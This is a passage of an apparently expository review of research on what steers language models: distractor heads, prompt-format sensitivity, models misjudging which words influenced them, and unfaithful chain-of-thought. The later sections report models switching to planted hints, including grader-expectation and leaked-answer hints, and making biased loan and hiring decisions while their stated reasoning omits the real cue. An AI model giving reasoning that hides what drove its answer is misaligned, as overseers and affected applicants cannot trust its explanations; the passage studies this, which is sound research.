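over many prompts. Here *a* is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and *d* is the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, without and with that text. A head that gives the distractor 30% of its attention and whose contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.5 scores 0.09.

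They then edited the models' activations in several ways.

| Edit | Needs a run without the distractor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the outputs of all heads in the middle third of the layers | Yes | Recovers 41–90% of the lost logit in four of the five models, but removes 45–87% of the benefit of helpful context |
| Restore the outputs of 20 intrusion heads | Yes | Recovers 18–93% of the logit lost to a short distractor in the same four models |
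| Stop about ten intrusion heads from reading the context | No | Recovers 57% of lost accuracy on average over four tasks |
| Replace the whole activation at the last position, in a late layer | Yes | Recovers 98% of lost accuracy |

Suppose an attention head's output is *P* + *U*, where *P* comes from the context and *U* from everything else, including the question. Stopping the head from attending to the context removes *P*, but it also scales *U* up to *U*/(1 − *a*), because the remaining attention weights must still add up to 1. Here *a* is the head's original attention weight on the context, so if *a* is 0.2, the question's contribution grows by a quarter.

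The controls support the choice of heads. Kukreja and colleagues selected the heads on one set of questions and tested them on another. Restoring 20 random heads recovered only 2–5% of the logit lost to a short distractor in those four models, and restoring heads with similar scores recovered 7–40%. Repeating the search on each task found at least nine of the same ten heads. The intrusion heads were mostly different from the heads that retrieve answers from helpful context, so blocking them did little harm when the context contained the answer. The effect persisted when the irrelevant text came after the question or in the middle of it. However, the difference in support for the correct answer was much smaller when the distractor was compared with neutral filler of the same length, so part of the damage seems to come from having any extra text.

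Several of the figures are less impressive than they look. Only differences between logits affect probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, a short distractor lowered the correct token's logit by 1.45 but its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28, so the competitor's logit fell by nearly as much. The 98% recovery is close to inevitable because in three of the four models the edit is made with about two of 32 layers left to run, when it amounts to copying in the blinded answer.

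The ten-head edit is the interesting one because it needs no blinded run. Its average includes a recovery of 63% on a set of medical questions, but the figure for the same task is 45% in the appendix, where all the edits are compared on the same conditions. On the factual prompts used to study the pathway, the ten-head edit raised the correct token's logit in Llama by only 0.009, less than a hundredth of the amount by which the distractor had lowered it. Reversing the loss seen in "The capital of Germany is" therefore apparently doesn't fully explain the improvement on the longer tasks.

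The edit doesn't distinguish relevant context from irrelevant context either. Somebody has to mark which part of the prompt is context. When the context contained both a useful sentence and an irrelevant one, blocking all of it made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models.

### Format and wording

An experimenter can't delete a prompt's format, so researchers compare several formats that ought to be equivalent. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that varies capitals, spacing, the punctuation after labels such as "Passage:", and the numbering of options. Their measure is

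$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{accuracy}(p_i) - \min_i \text{accuracy}(p_i),$$

where the $p_i$ are the formats tried. Trying more formats can only increase the spread, so figures based on ten formats and on 300 aren't comparable.

In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 percentage points across prompt formats. The median spread over 53 tasks, with ten formats each, was 7.5 points. No format was best for every model. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the result by at least 2 points.

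Much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording may have come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to fixed strings such as "A" and "B". Under that method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model graded the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. GPT-4.1-mini's was also about half a point, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 2 points or less. Those two models date from early 2025 and have had several successors, so wording probably has little effect on the average scores of current models.

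A model's average score can stay the same when its individual answers change, because a new template may turn as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. When people checked the answers of Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, only 73% of questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. Researchers ranking models can ignore this variation, but it matters to a user who asks a question in only one wording. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that models are more robust than previously believed is true of average scores but less clearly true of individual answers.

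### Prompts that look unrelated to the task

Ordinary variations in format are accidents. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched deliberately for instructions that steer a model although they appear to have nothing to do with its task. Their procedure needs only the model's outputs:

1. A generator model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 candidate instructions built around a persona, a tone or a ritual, while still requiring a direct answer to the user.
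2. A filter rejects any candidate that contains words from a list for that task, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics.
3. The target model answers training questions under each remaining candidate.
4. The generator writes 24 variations on the best five, and the test repeats on mostly new questions, for three rounds.
5. A separate set of questions decides the winner, which then faces a final test set.

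With the winning unrelated prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60% with the best general-purpose prompt and 68% with prompts from an optimiser that was allowed to mention the task. For the three smaller models, the unrelated prompts only roughly matched the best alternative.

The large gain probably comes from the instructions about how to present the answer, not from the unrelated content. With some of the general-purpose prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored around 50% on school arithmetic, which is implausibly low for such a model, so the scorer probably missed some of its answers. When the researchers replaced everything except the presentation instructions with gibberish, accuracy rose just as much (55% against 54%) on the one benchmark where they tested it.

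Batorski and colleagues also compared their prompts with direct instructions. On the graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B picked the first option 92% of the time when told to, 99.7% of the time with an indirect prompt, and only 57% of the time with gibberish. But they had asked the generator for prompts on themes of primacy, so the most effective prompts hinted at the goal without naming it, and the model may have inferred the goal from the hints.

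Steering towards particular kinds of number worked less well. Qwen3.5-27B gave prime answers to arithmetic problems 66% of the time when told to give only primes, compared with 15% under an indirect prompt. The other three models gave primes 14% or 15% of the time under indirect prompts. The study doesn't report how often the models give primes without steering, and 15% may be how often the correct answer is prime.

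The prompts seldom carried over to other benchmarks. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on school arithmetic with a prompt found for that benchmark, 85% with one found for harder mathematics, and 14% with one found for medical questions. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.1% with the medical prompt, probably because the prompt led it to answer with something like a letter when the task needed a number. But when the researchers searched on all seven benchmarks together, they found a single prompt for Qwen3.5-27B that did as well on average as the seven specialised ones. The poor transfer therefore results partly from searching on one benchmark at a time.

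### Error, artefact or ambiguity

If two wordings get different scores, the model may not have made a mistake. It may have given the same answer in a form that the scorer rejected, as with Gemma-2, or the wordings may call for different kinds of answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete with "love" or "football". When the prompt followed a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the model's top completions shifted to "Spanish". The sentence about Russia has no bearing on what Argentinians speak, but it shows what kind of answer the writer wants, so treating it as a distractor would mean discounting a useful cue.

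*POSIX* (2024) avoids this problem by defining sensitivity over rewordings that preserve the user's intent. Somebody still has to decide which rewordings do, which is a judgment of relevance, like deciding whether Spanish matters for a job. Typing errors are a borderline case because they preserve the intent but may remove some of the information. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems fell from 90% to 70% when the text contained swapped letters.

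There is a strong case for calling a difference between answers an error when readers agree that the two prompts express the same question, a fair scorer finds that the answers differ in substance, and they differ more often than answers do when the model runs repeatedly on one prompt. The flipped answers to graduate-level science questions come close to meeting these conditions. Hua and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the flips, and the templates left the questions themselves unchanged.

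### Why there is no neutral wording

Even a clear error caused by a prompt's wording is harder to discount than one caused by an inserted sentence. If the sentence about Maria's neighbour is deleted, the soap problem is still intact, and the model's answer to it is the blinded answer, given without the irrelevant sentence. Wording can't be deleted in this way because every question has to be worded somehow, and removing the label "Passage:" only produces another format.

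Suppose the logit difference between "yes" and "no" under wording *i* is

$$L_i = q + f_i,$$

where *q* is what the content contributes and $f_i$ is what the wording adds. Raising *q* by 1 and lowering every $f_i$ by 1 leaves all the measurements unchanged. Experiments can therefore show that one wording favours "yes" more than another, but not how much either departs from neutral. The lender with 100 files had the same difficulty in separating income from postcode.

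Averaging over many wordings is a reasonable substitute, but the result depends on which wordings are included. If three polite versions of a question give differences of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, the average is 0.4, or a 60% chance of "yes". Adding two curt versions at −0.8 and −1.0 lowers the average to −0.12 and the chance to 47%, which changes the preferred answer to "no". Using one standard format for all models doesn't help much either, because the best format differs between models. The model can't be relied on to choose the wording, since *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models can write alternative versions of a prompt but can't predict which will work best.

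## Whether a model recognises the words that steered it

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, a November 2026 study from the University of Melbourne, Jiang, Lei and colleagues deleted words one at a time to find those that had changed a model's output, then asked the same model about each of them. Many were words like "and", which nobody would think to list as a source of bias. The models often answered that deleting the word would change nothing, a mismatch the researchers call phantom context influence. They found it in all four open models they tested: Qwen-3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion.

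### Deleting one word at a time

In the researchers' main example, Qwen-3.5-4B was answering a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had written "While they are not a". The most probable next word was "complete", at 14.4%, followed by "significant", at 12.1%. The researchers then changed only one thing, deleting an "and" from 17 words earlier. "Complete" dropped to 8.5% and "significant" stayed at 12.1%, which made "significant" the most probable next word.

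This is leave-one-out testing, a counterfactual test in which the cue is one word. To measure how far the deletion moves the whole distribution over next tokens, from *P* to *Q*, Jiang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

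With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. When the researchers plotted it against the distance of the deleted word, they found isolated spikes, some far back in the text, rather than a smooth decline.

A large divergence may involve only words the model was never going to write, so they also defined a stricter category, the pivot word. A word is a pivot word if deleting it changes the most probable next token and the token the model actually generated was the most probable either before or after the deletion.

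A small change in probabilities can cause a flip, however. In the example, the divergence is only about 0.006 if all words other than "complete" and "significant" are grouped together, though separating them could raise it. The first choice changed because the two leading words were nearly tied. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change a model's output. Some pivot words may therefore be evidence of a near tie more than of a particular link between words, such as "and" and "complete".

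Deleting a word also moves every later word one place earlier. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) found that deleting function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") impaired models' grammatical judgments more than leaving the words in place and blocking attention to them. Part of a pivot word's apparent influence may therefore come from the change in later words' positions.

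Testing every generated word against every earlier one is expensive, since a 300-word answer contains 44,850 such pairs. Jiang and colleagues therefore devised a cheaper test for whole responses. They take the response the model gave to the full prompt, delete one prompt word, and measure how much the average log-probability per token of that same response changes:

$$\Delta_k = |L_{\text{without word } k} - L_{\text{full prompt}}|$$

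They count a word as influential if Δ is at least 0.1. Over a 200-token response, that adds up to a change of 20 in the log-probability, which makes the exact response about 485 million times more or less likely. This test needs one run per prompt word, but *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer runs can be enough for long prompts. If the model's behaviour satisfies a stability condition, the number of runs needed to estimate all the influences depends on the precision required and not on the prompt's length.

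### Asking the model about each word

For each pivot word, Jiang and colleagues showed the model the problem, its own reasoning so far with the pivot word in double brackets, and the word it had generated next. They asked whether deleting the bracketed word would change the next word, and allowed only yes or no as an answer. The correct answer was always yes, because a word counted as a pivot word only if deleting it changed the prediction.

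The Qwen models answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, depending on the model and the set of questions, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. The questions came from TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

These rates don't distinguish recognition from a general tendency to answer yes or no. A model that answered yes about every word would have a denial rate of 0% without recognising any of them, so Gemma's lower rates may only mean that it answers yes more readily. A fairer test would include words whose deletion had changed nothing.

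Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, included such a control for a more obvious cue, a user's suggested answer. They asked eleven frontier models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information it depended on, then reran the question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not originally given that answer, or if it gave the answer again in at least three reruns.

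Zhou and colleagues scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of influential suggestions it credited and the share of non-influential ones it did not credit. A model that always credits suggestions, never credits them or guesses would score 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and nine of them credited no more than 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, so it would have looked like the best model if the test had included only influential suggestions. But it also credited 65% of the non-influential ones, which brought its score down to about 0.53. GPT-5.5 scored 0.66, crediting 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the non-influential ones.

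The poor recognition in the Melbourne study is therefore probably not limited to small models or inconspicuous words. The omissions by Zhou and colleagues' models may have a different cause, though, since a model could recognise a suggestion's influence and still not mention it to the user.

### A different question about whole responses

Jiang and colleagues also asked the models about prompt words that had influenced a whole response. The table gives the share of these words that each model called inert and the number tested.

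| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 30.0% of 293 | 68.0% of 269 | 46.0% of 137 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 38.5% of 174 | 18.0% of 50 | 25.0% of 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7% of 102 | 26.5% of 226 | 41.2% of 119 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.1% of 158 | 19.8% of 308 | 9.1% of 154 |

The share of influential words that models labelled inert mostly falls further as the threshold for influence rises. Gemma-3-27B labelled only 1.4% of TruthfulQA words inert when Δ was at least 0.3. Qwen-3.5-9B is an exception on GSM8K, where the share rose to 44.2% among the 43 most influential words.

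However, the question in the prompt is whether the response uses the word's "value, quantity, or specific meaning", which is about relevance. A model can therefore truthfully answer no about a word whose deletion would change the response. The prompt also states that numbers are almost always load-bearing and that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. A model that follows these hints will call most function words inert, whether or not it can recognise which words affect its response. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this bias but did not test a more neutral wording.

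A similar hint made a large difference in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which asked models that process images and text what they would answer if one of the two were missing. The original prompt included a remark that the same answer was to be expected if the missing input added nothing. Removing that remark raised the median predicted rate of change on one dataset from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across all the alternative wordings, the models' answers still changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons. A neutral prompt might therefore lower the rates in the table considerably without making the models accurate. The question about pivot words contained no such hints, so its higher rates are better evidence that models miss influences on their own output.

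The difference between the two questions may also explain the mixed results on model size. Jiang and colleagues report that the contradiction doesn't shrink in larger models of the same family. This is mostly true for pivot words, but in the table above the larger model has the lower rate in five of the six comparisons. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) likewise found larger models better at editing a text to change their own classification of it. Finding such an edit mainly requires seeing which parts of the text support the answer, and models that understand text better will do this better. That skill helps much less in predicting the effect of deleting an "and". Telling a model to think about itself doesn't seem to help either. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) instructed models to imagine how they would respond to the edited input,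 and the overall results hardly changed.

### Shared verdicts and shared mistakes

If a model had privileged access to what influenced it, it should recognise pivot words that an outsider misses. Jiang and colleagues put the question about GSM8K pivot words to GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and human annotators, who were co-authors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models' own verdicts agreed with the outside models' verdicts at a kappa of 0.55 to 0.66 and with the annotators' at 0.57 to 0.65.

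The researchers take this as support for the verdicts. But every pivot word had changed the prediction, so whenever two judges agreed that a word had not, both were wrong. The outsiders had only the text and made many of the same mistakes. The model may be applying general ideas about which words matter in a text, as readers may have done in Nisbett and Wilson's Updike study, where outsiders' predictions nearly matched readers' reports.

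Three of the authors examined 150 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had said made no difference, and rated 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning step. The model was usually right that the word was irrelevant to the reasoning, but this didn't help it recognise that the word had influenced its output.

A word that a reader doesn't need may still be useful to a model. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a system to reconstruct the preceding text from the activations at a single token. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words like "the", and nouns gave some of the worst results. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to delete only function words and punctuation marks that could be removed without changing the meaning. Accuracy then fell in all four models on both benchmarks, for example from 43.0% to 40.3% for Llama-3-8B on MMLU. *The Changing Geometry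 of Grammar* (2026) studied two models that read text without generating it, and found that in their deeper layers, function words carried almost as much information about a document's topic as nouns did.

An "and" may therefore affect the next word because the model has gathered information about the preceding clause at that position. Deleting the "and" also removes this information, which may be relevant even though the conjunction itself is not. If it is relevant, the model would still be wrong to answer that the "and" had no influence, but its dependence on the word would not be a spurious association.

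### Suppressing the word the model calls inert

Jiang and colleagues turned the two measurements into a remedy that edits the model's cache. The vectors that an attention head averages are called values, and there is one for each token. The head sets the weights by scoring another vector for each token, its key, against a query vector from the current position and applying softmax to the scores. The program stores the keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The method has five steps:

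1. Generate a response, always choosing the most probable token.
2. Compute Δ for every word in the prompt.
3. Starting from the most influential word, ask the model whether the response depends on it. Stop at the first word it calls inert. If there is none, keep the original response.
4. Set that word's cached keys and values to zero.
5. Generate the response again from the edited cache.

Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 3.9 percentage points for Qwen-3.5-4B, 1.4 for Qwen-3.5-9B, 1.5 for Gemma-3-12B and 1.1 for Gemma-3-27B. The largest gain on one benchmark was 8.9 points, for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K. When the researchers sampled tokens at random on a subset of the questions, that gain was 5.5 points, and the models' average gains ranged from 1.3 to 2.5. On the GSM8K questions where the edit suppressed a word in Qwen-3.5-4B, 13.5% of the answers changed from wrong to right and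 4.6% from right to wrong.

To find out what the model's verdict contributed, Jiang and colleagues suppressed other words for comparison. These are the GSM8K results:

| Word suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Most influential | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Random candidate | 73.5% | 84.2% |
| Most influential that the model calls load-bearing | 71.7% | 82.0% |
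| Most influential that the model calls inert | 81.2% | 87.8% |

The contrast between 44.2% and 81.2% shows that influence alone is a poor guide to which words to suppress. In an arithmetic problem, the most influential word is often a number that the solution needs. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's labelling of words as load-bearing or inert, but the table suggests that something else contributed. The most influential word in any question has one of those two labels, so suppressing it should produce the same response as one of the last two conditions. For Qwen-3.5-4B, those conditions produced 28.3% and 18.8% wrong answers, so suppressing the most influential word should produce at most their sum, 47.1%. It produced 55.8%. Gemma-3-12B also exceeds its limit, with 32.1% against 30.2%.

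The likely reason is a rule that protects numbers. Such a rule can keep the 3 in "3 apples" without the model's verdict. The paper mentions a "numeric guard" in another comparison, and the unfiltered condition probably lacked it. The last two rows test the verdict more cleanly, with a difference of 9.5 points for Qwen and 5.8 for Gemma. The verdict is therefore informative, but less so than the headline contrast implies.

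The influence ranking is also informative. On GSM8K and a set of algebra problems, suppressing the top-ranked inert word raised the two models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.5 points for a randomly chosen inert word from lower in the ranking and 0.7 points for the least influential one.

A different model can judge whether the words are relevant. Qwen-3.5-4B scored 82.7% on GSM8K with GPT-5.6 as the judge and 83.0% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, both slightly better than with its own verdicts. For Gemma-3-12B, the choice of judge changed the score by at most 0.1 points. Because the method measures influence through deletions and any competent reader can judge relevance, its success is no evidence that the model has self-knowledge.

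### What suppression leaves in place

Zeroing a word's keys and values is different from deleting the word, because the word still receives attention. Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Zeroing the first token's key lowers its score to 0 and changes the weights to 21%, 58% and 21%. Its value is also zero, so the 21% of attention it receives adds nothing to the output. Blocking the token completely would have divided all the attention between the other two.

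By the time of the edit, later words in the prompt have also absorbed information from the suppressed word, and the edit doesn't remove it. In the Qwen models, information from the word can survive outside the cached keys and values too. According to Qwen's description of the 4-billion-parameter version, only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The others keep a running state of fixed size with no separate entry for each token, as *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains, so zeroing cached keys and values can't remove a word from that state.

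These differences had little effect on which word the method chose. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the words by zeroing instead of deletion, the method chose the same word on at least 90% of GSM8K questions for both models they checked. But the differences make the results harder to interpret, and the researchers caution that a better answer after suppression doesn't prove that the word was irrelevant.

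The list of suppressed words is another reason for caution. Four of the most frequent, "sentences", "at", "then" and "final", came from the instructions on how to respond, not the problems. "Concise" and "short" also appear, and suppressing "concise" might improve an answer just by letting the model reason for longer. The set-up seems to have held the models back, since Gemma-3-12B's responses ran up to a limit of 350 tokens and its unedited score on GSM8K was 86.5%, compared with 94.4% in Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Some of the improvement may therefore come from loosening an instruction that the model was right to follow. Repeating the experiment with only the words of the problem as candidates would show how much.

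## Biases that are missing from the model's stated reasoning

Jiang and colleagues had to ask their models about each word, but when a model reasons before it answers, a reader can look in the chain of thought for the cue that changed the answer. Many researchers already trust such readings. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

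### Planting a hint

Researchers usually check for this by planting a cue and seeing whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. Barez and colleagues recount that Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted hints about the answer and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

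Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to that option.
4. For those cases only, have Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depends on the hint or merely mentions it.

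The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second classifier searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
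| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the keyword search accepts any mention of the professor's belief. The models nearly always repeated the hint but cited it as a reason only about half the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible updates to the model. An acknowledgment rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model.

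Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint, and found them in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgment in their answers, but the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short answer would leave out the hint anyway.

Hints in a user's message may be an easy case. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on cues about the user's preferences, such as political leaning. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text either summarised the preference or implied it through raw material such as emails. All 15 models were less likely to state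 a decision to tailor the answer when the cue came from a tool, and also when it was only implied.

Suppose half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision to do so in 40% of those. The rate of silent adoption is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30% of all cases. The measured rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference appeared in a tool result than when it appeared in a user message. Some of the silent cases may be coincidences. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and took a side anyway could match it half the time, and the overall rate of matching was only 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by keeping only cases where the model took no side when it saw no cue.

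Newer models may state their reasoning more faithfully. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that automated behavioural audits still consistently find unfaithful reasoning, but that the trend is better in more powerful models.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Reasoning that omits a hint could be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short account of a model's computation must leave things out, and that a model that merely omitted the hint should mention it when given more attempts. They sampled 128 responses to each question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and a hint attributed to a professor, the estimated chance was almost 0.9 with 16 responses.

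That result is less reassuring for a user who reads only one response. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, but that user would still miss it 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava take the nearly flat curves for hints in metadata as a sign of real unfaithfulness, but a 0.1% chance of a mention per response would also produce a nearly flat curve. Only 36% of the responses that their automated judge flagged as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and such errors accumulate as *k* grows.

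In their other, more informative experiment, they measured the hint's direct effect by adding it while keeping the reasoning the model had written without it. They measured its indirect effect by leaving out the hint but inserting reasoning the model had written under its influence without mentioning it. For example, if the hinted answer starts at 10% and rises to 25% in the first case and 30% in the second, the direct effect is 15 points and the indirect effect is 20. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions.

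The unmentioned hint had therefore changed the reasoning, which had changed the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was told the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4. Deleting a hint after the model has reasoned would leave some of the hint's influence in place, and the reasoning would not show a reader where that influence came from.

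### Searching for cues nobody has listed

As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out, hint tests plant one known cue. Researchers can also look for contradictions in ordinary use, such as a model answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. A contradiction shows that the stated reasons are incomplete, but it doesn't show which cue they omit.

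Arcuschin and colleagues built their automated search to find the missing cues. It works as follows:

1. Sort the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and show three from each to OpenAI's o3, which proposes cues that might sway a biased decision-maker. It does not see the tested model's responses.
2. Have GPT-4.1-mini write two versions of each application, one that strengthens the cue and one that weakens or reverses it. Another model rejects cues whose edits change too much else.
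3. Run the tested model on the original applications and drop any cue it cites as a reason in more than 30% of them.
4. Run it on the pairs, starting with 20 applications per cluster and doubling the number at each stage. Drop any cue it cites in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.
5. Test whether the flips favour one version more than chance would explain.

The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that received the same decision. If *b* applications succeed only with the cue and *c* succeed only without it, the statistic is

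$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

With 60 flips one way and 30 the other, the test statistic is 900/90 = 10. If the cue made no difference, the flips would fall either way like coin tosses, and the probability *p* of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0016.

That would be convincing for a single cue. But if 20 cues had no effect, on average one would still have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of cues, giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the 60–30 split still passes. With 100 cues the threshold would be 0.0005 and the same split would fail. The search typically tested 30 to 190 cues per model, so the threshold was strict and the search probably missed some small biases.

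Checking the results after every stage would make false alarms more likely, so the search uses the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which requires much stronger evidence early on. In the example with 20 cues, the threshold halfway through the data would be about 0.00002 instead of 0.0025. The search also abandons a cue once its simulated chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together, the stopping rules reduced the number of model calls by about a third.

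### Small shifts, rarely explained

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3) on 1,336 hiring decisions, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They reported 52 unverbalized biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and an average of 3.4. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. An earlier, hand-designed study of the same résumés had already found some of these biases, but the effects of Spanish, English proficiency and formal writing were new.

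| Model and task | Version favoured | Shift, in points | Cue cited when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
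| QwQ-32B, hiring | Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

In one pair, a janitor with an income of $156,564 applied for a loan. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved him. Both explanations sound reasonable, and someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect that Claude had also given the other.

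About a third of the reported confidence intervals include zero, which seems to conflict with the significance tests. This is because the intervals come from a method for two independent groups, while the study compares two versions of the same applications. The paired test is therefore the better guide. For example, if 1,000 pairs produced the 60–30 split, the shift would be 3 points, and an interval that accounted for the pairing would run from about 1.1 to 4.9. If about half the applications succeeded, an interval that ignored the pairing would run from about −1.4 to 7.4.

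The citation rates are harder to interpret because the models sampled their responses at random, once per version, so some decisions would have flipped even if nothing had changed. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests of explanations often overlook this randomness. In the 60–30 example, chance might account for 30 flips each way, leaving only 30 that the cue caused. A model that cited the cue in 27 of those 30 and in none of the other 60 would have a citation rate of 30%, and the search would still classify the bias as unverbalized.

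The religion result holds despite this objection. With 2,500 applications and the reported *p* of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷, a 3.7-point shift implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against, for an excess of about 90. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the flips, or about 43. Even if all of those belonged to the excess, Claude failed to cite religion in more than half of the cases where it made the difference.

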